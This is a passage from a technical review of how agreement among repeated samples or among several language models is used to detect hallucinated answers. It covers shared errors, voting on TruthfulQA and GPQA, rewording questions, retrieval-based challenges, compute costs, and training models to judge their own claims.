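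The results were even worse for questions that nobody can answer. Between 88% and 93% of the models' responses were confident inventions, and the best agreement score had an AUROC of 0.50 for GPT-4o and Gemini and 0.59 for Llama. Chauhan classes most of these responses as entrenched. But for GPT-4o and Gemini, that label depended on an exact-match score that was zero for every response, so it isn't evidence that the samples gave invented answers with the same meaning.

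The consensus graphs of Ghosh and colleagues did better on a similar task. They roughly halved the number of answers to questions with false premises, so at least some of the invented answers must have varied across samples. Longer answers may help because they contain more invented details that can differ.

Chauhan suggests sorting the individual claims in a long answer into the same four categories, but hasn't tested this. One biography could then contain an entrenched myth about a person's education and confabulated dates for their career.

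### Does reasoning make wrong answers more alike?

Many recent models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. This makes them more accurate, but it could also lead different samples to the same wrong conclusion. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one can't show whether reasoning has this effect, because the two usually also differ in size, training data and other respects.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, avoided this problem by comparing each model with itself. Qwen3 models have a setting that turns reasoning on or off without changing their parameters. Althoubi ran the 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions both ways on 1,171 problems, with eight samples per problem at temperature 0.6. Althoubi also ran four other models as a wider check, bringing the total to 74,944 samples.

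The main measure is the collision index, which is the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem, picked at random, are identical. If $n$ samples are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the particular wrong answer $a$, the index is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Suppose six of the eight samples are wrong, with three giving one answer, two giving another and one giving a third. The index is then (3 × 2 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 0)/(6 × 5) = 8/30, or 0.27. It would be 1 if all six wrong answers matched and 0 if they all differed.

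If two of eight samples are correct and three of the other six share a mistake, the mistake would win a vote by three to two. The correct answer would win if the six wrong answers were all different.

| Benchmark | Model | Index, reasoning off | Index, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 8B | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| MATH-500 | 32B | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME (harder competition maths) | 8B | 0.14 | 0.26 |
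| AIME | 32B | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC (competition maths) | 8B | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| AMC | 32B | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond (science, four options) | 8B | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| GPQA Diamond | 32B | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects, ten options) | 8B | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| MMLU-Pro | 32B | 0.59 | 0.77 |

The index rose in all ten comparisons. If reasoning had no effect and the comparisons were independent, this would happen about once in a thousand times. But they may not be independent, because they come from only two models. Four of the differences are also small enough, given the number of problems, that chance alone could explain each one.

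A second concern is that reasoning solves the easier problems, so the two averages cover different sets of errors. Althoubi repeated the comparisons using only problems on which the model made at least two errors in both modes. One comparison had too few such problems, and in the other nine the index rose by about as much as before.

Voting stayed about as useful overall, because reasoning also reduced the number of problems where shared errors could decide the vote. Althoubi counted the problems on which fewer than half of the samples were correct, because on these the vote depends on how the wrong answers are spread. Their average share across the ten comparisons fell from 36.9% to 13.6%. The two effects roughly cancelled out. On MATH-500, going from one sample to eight removed about a quarter of the errors, both for the four models that reasoned and for the four that didn't.

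The balance may be less favourable for questions of fact, because reasoning can correct an arithmetic error but can't supply a fact, such as a birthplace, that the model never learned. On the maths benchmarks, reasoning cut the share of problems at risk by a factor of 3.4 to 6.5. On the two multiple-choice tests, which depend more on knowledge, the factor was only 1.4 to 1.6, while the collision index rose by a similar amount.

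That is an extrapolation, because every test in the study had one short answer that a program could check. Calculating the index for a whole biography would require first matching up its claims across samples, but the index does apply to individual details. In Qwen's biographies of the footballer Roman Pavlyuchenko, the five different wrong birth dates give an index of 0, while the four matching errors about his youth team give an index of 1. It is still unknown whether reasoning makes biographical errors more likely to match across samples.

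### Why agreement still helps on TruthfulQA

Most published results show that using agreement across samples improves performance on TruthfulQA, even though the benchmark tests popular misconceptions, which voting would be expected to reinforce. Universal self-consistency and integrative decoding both raised truthfulness in their original tests. Oh and Lee also found that ordinary voting raised accuracy on a multiple-choice version, from 57.2% to 63.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 72.6% to 75.2% for Qwen3 8B, and from 73.9% to 75.0% for Llama 3.3 70B.

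The likely explanation is that models don't necessarily fall for every misconception a test targets. TruthfulQA's questions cover 38 categories, and some are only mildly misleading. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) gives the example of a question about whether tap water is safe to drink, where the right answer is that it depends on where you are. Voting strengthens whichever answer a model already gives most often, which may be the truth on one question and the myth on another.

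Suppose a model answers truthfully 70% of the time on 60 of 100 questions, and 20% of the time on the other 40. Assume for simplicity that all untruthful answers to a given question repeat the same myth.

| Questions | Truthful, one sample | Truthful, vote over five samples |
|---|---|---|
| 60 where the truthful answer is more common | 70% | 84% |
| 40 where the myth is more common | 20% | 6% |
| All 100 | 50% | 53% |

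The vote raises the average even though it makes the results worse on 40 of the questions. If the group sizes were reversed, the vote would lower the average from 40% to 37%.

This explanation is an inference, because the TruthfulQA results don't show which questions gained and which lost. Bahuguna measured this on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. He drew 64 samples per question from two small models and compared a vote over all of them with a single sample.

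| | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, one sample | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Average accuracy, vote over 64 | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Questions on which voting lowered accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |

Voting lowered accuracy on most of the questions but raised the average for both models. For Qwen, the largest drop on a single question was 47 points and the largest gain was 66. Bahuguna fixed the prediction in advance and confirmed it on 151 questions not used to form it. The Llama result is less informative, because random guessing among four options would score 25%.

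Oh and Lee's results on free-form TruthfulQA questions show signs of the same thing. With Llama 3.1 8B, Latent Self-Consistency picked the most common answer 93.0% of the time, but only 43.5% of its picks were truthful. Even if the most common answer was truthful in all of the 7.0% of cases where the method missed it, that answer was truthful on at most 50.5% of the questions. Always picking the most common answer would therefore have given an untruthful answer on at least 49.5% of them. Latent Self-Consistency's picks were still slightly more truthful than a single sample.

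Vaguer answers, some fact-checking during selection and leaked test questions probably contribute to the gains too.

Where shared mistakes are common enough, the average score falls too. *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026) reports that a vote over three runs of a Gemini model scored 77.4% on questions about videos, compared with 78.5% for a single ordinary call. The runs tended to make the same mistake, such as counting one person twice because they appeared in two shots.

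### What agreement can certify

High agreement among samples is good evidence that a model tends to give a particular answer to a prompt. How strongly it indicates that the answer is true depends on the model and the question.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 samples that 53 people had collected for a graduate computer science course. The samples came from three of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 samples per question on GPQA Diamond and AIME. Majority answers were more often correct when more samples agreed, but the relationship was weak, with correlations of 0.20 to 0.59.

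Samples from GPT-4.1, the largest of the three models, agreed with each other the most. On GPQA Diamond, at least 80% of its samples matched on 77% of questions, and the majority answer was wrong on 48% of those. For the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, prompted to reason step by step, the error rate at the same level of agreement was 28%. A rule that accepts any answer with at least 80% agreement would therefore have very different results for the two models.

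The participants wrote their own prompts and didn't record the exact model versions. Ding later reran part of the comparison on 48 questions with recorded versions and again found GPT-4.1 more consistent than the mini model but no more accurate. Part of the agreement came from the models favoring options in certain positions, which can't happen in a biography. On the short factual questions of Wei and colleagues, o1-preview's agreement matched its accuracy much better.

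Training can reverse the relationship between agreement and accuracy. *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization* (2026) compared training methods on unfamiliar problems, sampling 16 solutions to each. As agreement increased above 60%, the majority answer's accuracy rose from 0.60 to 0.89 under one method but fell from 0.53 to 0.43 under another.

Weighting votes by the model's own confidence doesn't seem to help. Bahuguna looked at samples from Qwen2.5 7B that disagreed with the majority and measured the odds the model gave its chosen option over the next most likely one. The typical odds were at least 780 million to one. By the time the model reaches the final letter, its reasoning has apparently already settled the answer, right or wrong. Althoubi tried seven ways of weighting votes by confidence, across eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations was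 significantly better than an ordinary vote, and the weighted vote nearly always chose the same answer.

Choosing a different sample over the majority answer also can't fix a mistake that every sample shares. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) distinguishes rescues, which replace a wrong answer with a right one, from regressions, which do the opposite. A rescue requires a correct alternative, which in this case the method would have to produce some other way.

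Agreement filtering therefore changes the kind of errors in an answer as well as their number. Suppose a model makes 100 claims, of which 80 are true, 15 are inventions that vary between samples and five are misconceptions. At the survival rates worked out earlier for a three-out-of-five vote, about 67 of the true claims would remain, along with all five misconceptions and almost none of the inventions. The share of false claims would fall from 20% to 7%, but nearly all of those left would be misconceptions. With a threshold of four out of five, the share of false claims would be about 10%, because the vote would remove many more true claims than misconceptions.

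## Can a different question or a different model expose a shared mistake?

To expose mistakes that every sample repeats, researchers have tried rewording the question, asking other models and looking for outside evidence.

### Rewording the question

The number 3691 is prime, but in 2023 OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo repeatedly answered that it is not, sometimes giving its factors as 7 and 13 and sometimes as 7 and 19. When asked whether the only factors of 3691 are itself and one, the same model correctly answered yes.

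*SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) builds a general test on this effect. The model writes ten rewordings of a question, discards any whose meaning has changed, and answers each of the others once. It then judges whether each new question-answer pair means the same as the original pair. Comparing the answers alone wouldn't work, because "yes" to one wording can mean the same as "no" to another. The more pairs disagree with the original, the more likely the original answer is wrong.

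On questions about prime numbers, resampling answers to the same question separated true answers from false ones with an AUROC of 0.66, while rewording the question raised it to 0.99. On questions about the states and universities of US senators, rewording raised the AUROC from 0.56 to nearly 1. But every number in the test was prime, and the right answer to every senator question was no. A model that answered yes to every reworded prime question and no to every reworded senator question would have scored just as well without any knowledge of either subject. The gains were smaller on more ordinary questions, from 0.74 to 0.81 on HotpotQA and from 0.71 to 0.77 on NQ-open.

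Zhang and colleagues also put the questions to another model, Guanaco-33B, and combined the results. This raised the AUROC on HotpotQA to 0.87 but made no difference on NQ-open. On a set of false answers about senators, the combined score caught only 85.6%, compared with 97.0% for rewording alone, because Guanaco often declined to answer.

Rewording a question can expose a mistake that depends on the phrasing, but not one that the model makes with any phrasing. Newer models still repeat many mistakes when questions are reworded, as the financial test of GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed.

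### Taking a claim out of its biography

Long answers can also produce false agreement because a model that has invented one detail writes later sentences to fit it. Suppose a model mistakenly calls Marven a chemist. It might then add a doctorate in chemistry, a laboratory and a chemistry prize. If four of five samples start with the same mistake, the claims that follow from it can also get high support scores, so a single wrong guess looks like agreement on several facts.

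Fan, Duan and Xu (2026), in *IUQ*, illustrate this with a model that got a historical figure's profession wrong and made up a life story to match. Several samples told much the same false story. But when asked only about the profession, in a new session, the model gave inconsistent answers. Their method therefore questions the model about each claim separately:

1. The model writes five long answers at temperature 1 and splits them into claims.
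2. For each claim, it writes up to three short questions that the claim would answer.
3. It answers each question three times in a new session, without seeing the long answer.
4. It estimates what share of these short answers contradict the claim or the claims before it.

If $d_j$ is the average share of contradictions for claim $j$, the weight of doubt on claim $i$ is

$$W(c_i) = \sum_{j=1}^{i} d_j \, e^{-\lambda(i-j)}$$

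A doubtful profession therefore also casts doubt on the laboratory and the prize, but the effect fades with distance. The method combines this weight with the ordinary support score. (The published formula multiplies the two to get the claim's uncertainty. Taken literally, this would make a claim more uncertain when more samples support it, so one of the terms is presumably meant to be reversed.)

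Fan and colleagues tested six models with 24 billion parameters or more. On biographies, their method had an average AUROC of 0.864, compared with 0.833 for the support score and 0.841 for closeness centrality. On LongFact, it averaged 0.740, compared with 0.723 and 0.714. The gains are small for a method that uses about 47% more tokens than the graph-based one, and with GPT-4o it did no better than closeness centrality on biographies. Most of the improvement came from asking separate questions, since letting doubt spread to later claims added less than 0.01 to the AUROC.

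Those questions work best alongside the support score. A score based only on the token probabilities of the short answers reached just 0.71 on biographies and 0.60 on LongFact. Bouchard and colleagues also got weak results from turning claims into questions.

The separate session removes the influence of the biography but not of the model's training. If a model has learned that Marven won the Linden Medal, it will name the medal again when asked about her awards.

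### Do other models make the same mistake?

A model from another company may have learned different errors. Tan and colleagues took the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer in every sample and found that Llama 3.1 70B repeated the error on only 9.6% of them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) seems to offer evidence against this. In its test of 15 models, when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

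The two figures measure different things. The chance that model B shares model A's mistake is a product of two probabilities:

$$P(\text{B makes the same mistake} \mid \text{A wrong}) = P(\text{B wrong} \mid \text{A wrong}) \times P(\text{same mistake} \mid \text{both wrong})$$

The 87% corresponds only to the last term, while the 9.6% covers the whole product and includes only errors that Llama repeats in every sample. Suppose model B fails on 30 of 100 questions that model A got wrong, and gives the same wrong answer as A on 26 of those 30 (87%). If B repeats only a third of those 26 errors in every sample, about nine remain. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that reflects both terms. It divides the number of cases in which two models give the same wrong answer by the number in which at least one is wrong.

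Other estimates of the last term are lower than 87% but still well above chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) gives averages of 42% for models on a Hugging Face leaderboard and 60% for models on the HELM benchmark, at least roughly double the chance rate. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA Diamond questions. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong, they chose the same option 50% to 71% of the time. Their preferences for certain answer letters would have produced only 27% to 38% agreement. But each comparison had only 12 to 15 questions that both models got wrong, and the difference for Claude Opus 4.7 could be due to chance.

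The way the 87% was averaged may also inflate it. If the figure is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, it is at least 50% when two models fail and always 100% when only one does.

Part of the agreement comes from the multiple-choice format. A question with four options has only three wrong answers, and question writers usually try to make those tempting. Tan and colleagues used open questions, which leave more room for mistakes to differ. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, counted how often four models from different companies all gave the same wrong answer. This happened on none of the 60 AIME problems, whose answers can be any whole number up to 999, but on 3.0% of GPQA questions and 14.3% of MMLU-Pro questions.

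Liu attributes the high rate on MMLU-Pro to its answer options. But MMLU-Pro has ten options per question and GPQA only four, so wrong answers should coincide less often on MMLU-Pro. The scores were also oddly low. A vote among the four models scored 37% on GPQA, but Ding measured 63% for one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 48 of the questions. A fault in the prompts or in the answer matching could have made some correct answers count as shared errors.

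Similar training is another likely cause. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that models agree more on errors when they have the same developer, the same architecture or a similar size. Two Llama models, one apparently built on the other, gave the same wrong answer in 97% of the cases where both failed. More accurate models, which are the ones most worth consulting, also shared more errors.

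Some shared mistakes come from flawed questions. Two of the ten hardest questions in the Colombian test referred to a document that the prompt didn't include, and another offered the option "thirty percent (10%)". In Ding's test, all four models chose D on a question whose official answer, B, may be wrong.

For biographies, this suggests that another model is more useful for catching an invented birth year than for catching a popular misconception, because two models are unlikely to generate the same wrong year but may well have been trained on text that repeats the same misconception.

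### Why a vote can lose to its best member

In the Colombian test, a vote among all 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The vote still scored well above the models' average of about 75% and beat all but the top four. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting doesn't help because the models fail together, which is too strong given these results.

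Weak models probably explain much of the gap to Gemini. Eight of the 15 models scored below 73%, and eight votes are a majority. Shared errors also matter, because the weak models could have outvoted the strong ones only by choosing the same wrong option.

Manrique and colleagues also note that at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. With four options per question, at least one of 15 models guessing independently at random would be right 98.7% of the time. The 98.4% figure alone therefore doesn't support their inference that the group as a whole had the knowledge to answer the questions.

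Kallem (2026), in *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, found a similar pattern with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Across four benchmarks, a vote among them averaged 52.2%, below both the 55.6% from using the best model for each benchmark and the 54.6% from a vote over five samples of Llama 3 8B alone. A program trained to weigh the answers, partly by their similarity and each model's track record, reached 60.3%.

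On TruthfulQA questions that had a noncommittal option, the program chose a plausible falsehood 26.1% of the time, compared with 36.4% for the vote. But it needed hundreds of labelled questions from each benchmark. The TruthfulQA figures are also doubtful, because Kallem describes using 1,000 questions from the benchmark, which has only 817.

Voting across models did better in Liu's tests. Qwen3-235B wrote 12 solutions to each problem, and Liu compared its most common answer with the answer favoured by the panel of four models, which included Qwen. On AIME 2024, the panel's choice was right 56.7% of the time and Qwen's most common answer 36.7%. On a set of olympiad problems, the figures were 72.6% and 65.4%. On GPQA, the panel led by only 2.6 points, which could be due to chance.

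Some of this gain came from consulting models that could solve problems Qwen couldn't. The panel got 70.0% of the AIME problems right when it answered them directly, while a perfect selector choosing from Qwen's solutions could have got only 56.7%. Liu also compared panels of similar accuracy and concluded that differences between models' errors help independently of accuracy.

A mixed panel therefore has the clearest advantage when the models are all fairly strong and the question allows many different wrong answers. If one model is known to be much better than the rest, using it alone may be better.

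### Having another model check the answer

A second model can also help without producing its own answer. In the cross-model probe of Tan and colleagues, the second model reads the question and the first model's answer, and a small classifier uses the second model's internal activity to estimate whether the answer is wrong. The final score is a weighted average of this estimate and one from a similar classifier on the first model.

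Adding the second model raised the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.87 for self-consistent errors by Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ. Across four models and two question sets, the gains ranged from 0.01 to 0.08 when the classifier was trained and tested on the same question set, and from 0.05 to 0.10 when it was trained on one set and tested on the other.

Tan and colleagues suggest that a larger model from a different family works best. Their results for Qwen2.5-7B on SciQ indicate that size matters more than family. Qwen2.5-7B's own classifier had an AUROC of 0.825.

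| Second model | Second model's classifier alone | Both classifiers combined |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.87 | 0.88 |

Changing the model family added about 0.01, while moving from a 3-billion-parameter model to one with 70 billion or more added about 0.03. With Qwen2.5 72B, the best weighting gave no weight to the original model's classifier. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the larger model's broader knowledge, in which case it might be simpler to have the larger model answer the question. The probe also requires labelled examples and access to the second model's internal activity.

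### Searching for evidence against the answer

*Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) tested whether retrieved documents could overturn a unanimous mistake in a medical question-answering system that draws eight answers from Qwen3 8B. On three multiple-choice benchmarks, all eight answers agreed from the start on 55% to 59% of the questions. When they agreed, the shared answer was wrong 13.4% of the time on MedQA, 17.7% on the medical part of MMLU-Pro and 22.3% on MedMCQA. On a much harder set of expert-level questions, the unanimous answer was wrong 79.0% of the time.

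For each unanimous answer, the model writes two to four search queries meant to find evidence against it. The system retrieves up to eight documents from a medical collection, and the model answers eight more times with those documents in the prompt. It is instructed to take the evidence seriously but change the answer only if the evidence warrants it.

When challenged with documents, the majority switched away from 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of the correct ones. These switches depended on the documents' content. On MedQA, the same challenge without documents changed none of the 746 unanimous answers, and unrelated documents changed only 1.0% of the wrong ones.

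Adopting the new answers would still be a mistake, because correct answers greatly outnumber wrong ones. On MedQA, 100 of the unanimous answers were wrong and 646 were correct. The test changed 14 of the wrong answers and about 27 of the correct ones, so accuracy would fall even if all 14 changes led to the right option.

Wang and colleagues therefore use the test to decide which questions to refer to a clinician. They score each unanimous answer by how many of the eight new answers stay the same and by whether the reasons behind the original eight support one another. With the error rate capped at 15%, the system answered 55% of the unanimous MedQA questions and got 9.0% of them wrong. Declining the other 45% reduced the error rate by about a third.

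The results also depend on how easily a model changes its answers. Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 54.2% of its wrong unanimous answers on one benchmark, but it also abandoned as many as 28.3% of its correct ones. All three models tested had about 8 billion parameters and answered only multiple-choice questions. Larger models may be better at evaluating evidence. Web access removed most of the errors in OpenAI's biography tests, though those models could look up facts from the start and didn't have to abandon an answer they had already given.

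### What would catch the Linden Medal?

The best remedy for the false claim about the Linden Medal depends on why the model makes it. If the model tends to finish a botanist's biography with a prize, asking separately about Marven's awards may produce several different answers. If the model has confused her with the colleague who won, a model from another company may answer correctly, but a vote would help only if enough of the other models did too.

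Errors in the sources are the hardest to expose. If a widely copied web page wrongly lists Marven as the winner, the model will probably repeat the claim however the question is worded, and other models may have learned it from the same page. A search for counter-evidence might find only more copies. Correcting the claim would then require an independent record, such as the prize committee's own list of winners.

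## What does repeated sampling cost, and how can the cost be cut?

Agreement methods already multiply the computation needed to answer a question, and rewording questions, consulting other models and searching for evidence add more. An agreement method uses computation to generate the samples, compare them and write the final answer. The user also has to wait, but the wait grows more slowly than the computation because some of the work can run in parallel.

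### A 1,000-token answer with eight samples

Suppose a method draws eight answers from a model, each 1,000 tokens long, or about 750 words. The question and instructions take up 100 tokens.

Estimating the cost of claim filtering also requires assuming that each sample contains 100 claims, about as many as Llama 3's answers on LongFact, and that the method filters one sample by checking it against the other seven. The model splits that sample into claims of 15 tokens each, then checks each claim against each of the other samples in a separate yes-or-no call that reads 1,100 tokens. Seventy claims remain, and the model turns them into 700 tokens of prose.

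| | Greedy decoding | Universal self-consistency | Claim filtering | Integrative decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens written for the samples | 0 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Tokens written to compare them | 0 | 10 | 2,200 | 0 |
| Tokens written for the final answer | 1,000 | 0 | 700 | 8,000 |
| Tokens read | 100 | 8,900 | 773,050 | 10,400 |
| Writing steps that must follow one another | 1,000 | 1,010 | 3,201 | 2,000 |

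Integrative decoding's final answer is only 1,000 tokens long, but the model has to process each token eight times, once for each copy of the prompt. Reading a token takes roughly as much arithmetic as writing one, but a model can read many tokens at once, so reading is much faster and companies usually charge less for it.

Universal self-consistency uses the least compute of the three methods, since almost all the text it generates is the samples themselves. Claim filtering uses a lot of compute, nearly all of it to reread a whole sample for every claim. Checking all 100 claims against a sample in one call would cut the tokens read for the checks from 770,000 to about 18,000, though the model might check each claim less carefully. Using a small entailment classifier for the checks would also reduce compute.

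### Why parallel samples save time but not computation

The samples don't depend on one another, so a model can generate all eight at once. To generate each token, a graphics processor (GPU) has to load the model's parameters from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. Samples in the same batch share each load. On an otherwise idle GPU, eight samples may therefore take little longer than one.

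The GPU still does eight times as much arithmetic and needs memory for eight unfinished answers. On a busy server, the seven extra samples also use capacity that could have gone to other users.

Some steps can't run in parallel. Integrative decoding can't start its merged answer until the samples are finished, so it needs about twice as many sequential generation steps as greedy decoding. Claim filtering also has to wait for the splitting and rewriting.

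### Measured delays

Cheng and colleagues timed Llama 3 8B on TruthfulQA with four samples, a batch size of 64 and a single A100 GPU. The table gives the time per token relative to greedy decoding.

| Method | Relative time per token |
|---|---|
| Universal self-consistency | 9.1 |
| Integrative decoding | 11.0 |
| Self-reflection | 19.3 |
| Fine-grained self-consistency | 19.3 |
| Self-endorsement, regeneration | 71.4 |
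| Self-endorsement, selection | 82.1 |

The token counts behind these figures exclude intermediate steps, so each figure is presumably the total time divided by the length of the final answer. Integrative decoding with four samples processes eight written tokens for each token of the final answer, so a ratio of 11 is plausible. Universal self-consistency is slower than its token count suggests. The prompt specifies only how the reply should start, so the model may be spending extra time explaining its choice.

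The paper gives greedy decoding's speed as both 0.10 milliseconds per token and 976 tokens per second. These figures differ by a factor of about ten, so only the relative speeds are usable.

The test also leaves out long answers, where the gaps between methods should be much larger. Self-endorsement checks every fact in every sample against all the other samples, so it makes $k(k-1)N$ checks for $k$ samples with $N$ facts each. That is 36 checks for four short answers with three facts each, and 9,000 for ten LongFact answers with 100 facts each.

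The ratios also don't apply to integrative decoding's gains on LongFact, which took 16 samples. Someone running one question at a time would probably see smaller ratios, because a batch of 64 already keeps the GPU busy.

The obvious alternative to repeated sampling is a larger model. Cheng and colleagues report that integrative decoding helped Llama 2 13B more than switching to Llama 2 70B would have, and say that it can also cost less. Whether it does depends on how busy the GPU is. With four samples, the smaller model processes at least eight tokens for each token of the answer, so it does more arithmetic than the larger model (8 × 13 billion is 104 billion, compared with 70 billion). But if loading the parameters takes most of the time, the smaller model has the advantage, because loading 13 billion parameters twice is still much less than loading 70 billion once.

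### How the number of comparisons grows

Checking $N$ claims against $m$ whole samples takes $m \times N$ comparisons. Splitting the samples into claims as well, and comparing claims with claims, takes about $m \times N^2$. For 25 claims and ten samples, Bouchard and colleagues calculate 250 comparisons for the first method and 6,250 for the second, which they left out of their tests because of the computation it requires.

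The 250 comparisons per prompt took about two and a half hours on a single T4 GPU for one model's answers to one set of prompts. At that rate, comparing claims with claims would have taken more than 60 hours for each of the study's ten combinations of model and prompt set.

Graph-based scoring takes a lot of extra computation for almost no improvement in accuracy. It needs about 750 comparisons, because the combined list of claims from all the samples is roughly three times as long as the list from one answer. It also needs about 31 extra language model calls, most of them to split the samples and merge their claims, while the support score needs 11.

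Turning each claim into a question takes even more computation. In the same study, the model wrote one question and six answers for each claim, or about 175 extra calls for a 25-claim answer. Scoring sentences instead of claims takes only 50 comparisons, and ordinary software can split the answer into sentences, but the scores are less accurate.

Consensus graphs use fewer helper-model tokens than uncertainty-aware decoding because they compare samples mostly by word alignment. When Ghosh and colleagues tested both, the graphs used 13,392 helper-model tokens per answer and uncertainty-aware decoding used 76,220, not counting the tokens used to generate the samples. Uncertainty-aware decoding kept more true claims, so a fairer comparison is tokens per true claim, which were about 700 for the graphs and 2,800 for uncertainty-aware decoding.

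### Drawing fewer samples

The simplest way to reduce computation is to use only about five comparison samples when scoring claims. The support score hardly improves beyond that, so using ten roughly doubles the computation for almost no benefit. Bouchard and colleagues found that extra samples didn't help at all when a score started out barely better than chance.

This applies to scoring the claims in an existing answer. A method that pools claims can still gain from a sixth sample, which may contain true claims that the first five left out. Integrative decoding was also still improving at 16 samples.

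A vote can stop even earlier, as soon as the remaining samples can't change the result. Suppose a model gives one short answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. In a vote over five samples, the first three agree 73% of the time, which decides the vote. Stopping as early as possible takes 3.3 samples on average and always gives the same winner as the full vote. Drawing three samples at once, and two more only if needed, takes 3.5 on average and at most two rounds of waiting.

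Early stopping works less well for long answers. Suppose an answer has 25 claims, each of which independently appears in 90% of the samples, and the filter keeps claims that appear in at least three of five samples. The chance that the first three samples settle all 25 claims is $0.73^{25}$, or about 1 in 2,600. On average, about seven claims would still be unsettled. A practical rule would have to stop with some claims unsettled, or ask about them separately.

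Early stopping also spends the least on questions where the model repeats the same mistake, because those samples agree immediately.

### Sampling only on hard questions

Many questions don't need repeated sampling. On MATH-500, Althoubi found that going from one sample to eight raised accuracy by an average of 1.1 percentage points for models that reasoned before answering, and by 3.5 points for models that didn't. The reasoning models therefore generated more than 600 extra answers for each additional question they got right.

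Sampling only on the hard questions would avoid most of this waste, but it requires a way to recognise them that takes little compute. Althoubi cites two failed attempts. Bahuguna tried three signals for deciding which science questions to vote on, and none worked. Ding used confidence to route questions among three models of different sizes and got 36% right, while always using the middle-sized model got 40%.

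The length of the first answer can help predict whether it is correct without extra sampling, since harder problems tend to produce longer solutions. In Althoubi's tests, length separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.97 on open-ended maths, but only 0.52 to 0.80 on multiple-choice questions. A cut-off that works for maths may therefore be useless for biographies.

Confidence thresholds may not carry over between models either. Althoubi fitted a combined confidence score to one family of models and applied it to another. The average gap between the score and actual accuracy was 0.34, compared with 0.10 for a score fitted to the second family.

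### Weighting the votes

Another idea is to get more out of the samples already drawn by giving more weight to those in which the model is more confident. This would take almost no extra compute, because most confidence signals come from text and probabilities the model has already produced.

But in the 280 comparisons that Althoubi reported in September 2026, it never significantly beat plain voting. Even before correcting for the number of tests, only five comparisons passed the 5% significance threshold, fewer than the 14 expected by chance.

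Weighting the votes changed the answer only 1.5% of the time, and the weighted vote was right in 56.3% of those cases, a gain of about two correct answers per thousand votes. Training a program to combine six signals didn't help on benchmarks it hadn't seen.

The tests covered weighting, not discarding low-confidence samples before the vote, which might work better.

### Reusing work the model has already done

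A server can store the results of processing a prompt and reuse them for any request that begins with exactly the same text. All eight samples begin with the same question, so the model needs to process it only once. In the worked example, this saves just 700 tokens of processing. If the question came with a 20,000-token document, reuse would save about 140,000 more.

If every claim check puts the sample first and the claim last, the model can read each sample once and reuse the result for all 100 claims. In the worked example, this cuts the tokens read for the checks from 770,000 to 77,000.

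Integrative decoding could save work in a similar way, because each copy's input begins with the question and a sample, which the model already processed when it wrote that sample. The text has to match exactly, so reusing this work would require changing the templates that Cheng and colleagues published, which begin the sampling and merging inputs with different words.

They also suggest merging predictions only at the few difficult tokens. In the Marven biography, one copy could write "Ilse Marven was born in" alone, and the predictions of all the copies could then be merged to choose the city. The other copies would still have to process the words they had skipped, but they could do so all at once.

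### Training a model to judge its own claims

Much of the computation can be done once, during training, instead of every time someone asks a question. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained a model to reason about a question, list the claims it could make and give each one a confidence between 0 and 1. A program drops the claims whose confidence is below a threshold, and another prompt turns the rest into prose. This method filters claims by the model's own confidence instead of the support score, so it needs one set of claims instead of several complete answers.

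The model first learns the format from examples whose confidence values a larger model has corrected using retrieved evidence. It then trains on pairs of outputs that make the same claims, one with better confidence values than the other. A final stage rewards accuracy by adding 0.4 points for each true claim and subtracting 0.6 for each false one, so including a claim raises the expected score only if it is more than 60% likely to be true.

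Factual accuracy rose from 45.7% to 65.9% on biographies and from 74.5% to 90.2% on LongFact. The confidence values remained a weak guide, with an AUROC on biographies of 0.69 for the original model and 0.68 after training.

In *Do I Really Know?*, Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) trained models to check short answers before giving them. The model answers a question, then writes a related question and answers that too. It then answers the original question again and compares its two answers to it. If they disagree, the model declines to answer. The training examples include false answers, but the training method excludes them from the text the model learns to write.

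The table shows TriviaQA results for the original model, a method that declines to answer when repeated samples disagree, and one version of the training. The remaining questions went unanswered.

| Model | Original: right / wrong | Repeated sampling: right / wrong | Trained: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.0% / 22.0% | 74.0% / 11.3% | 74.7% / 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.9% / 14.8% | 58.4% / 2.1% | 75.8% / 9.7% |
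| Qwen2.5 7B | 67.1% / 32.2% | 54.9% / 6.9% | 61.1% / 10.5% |

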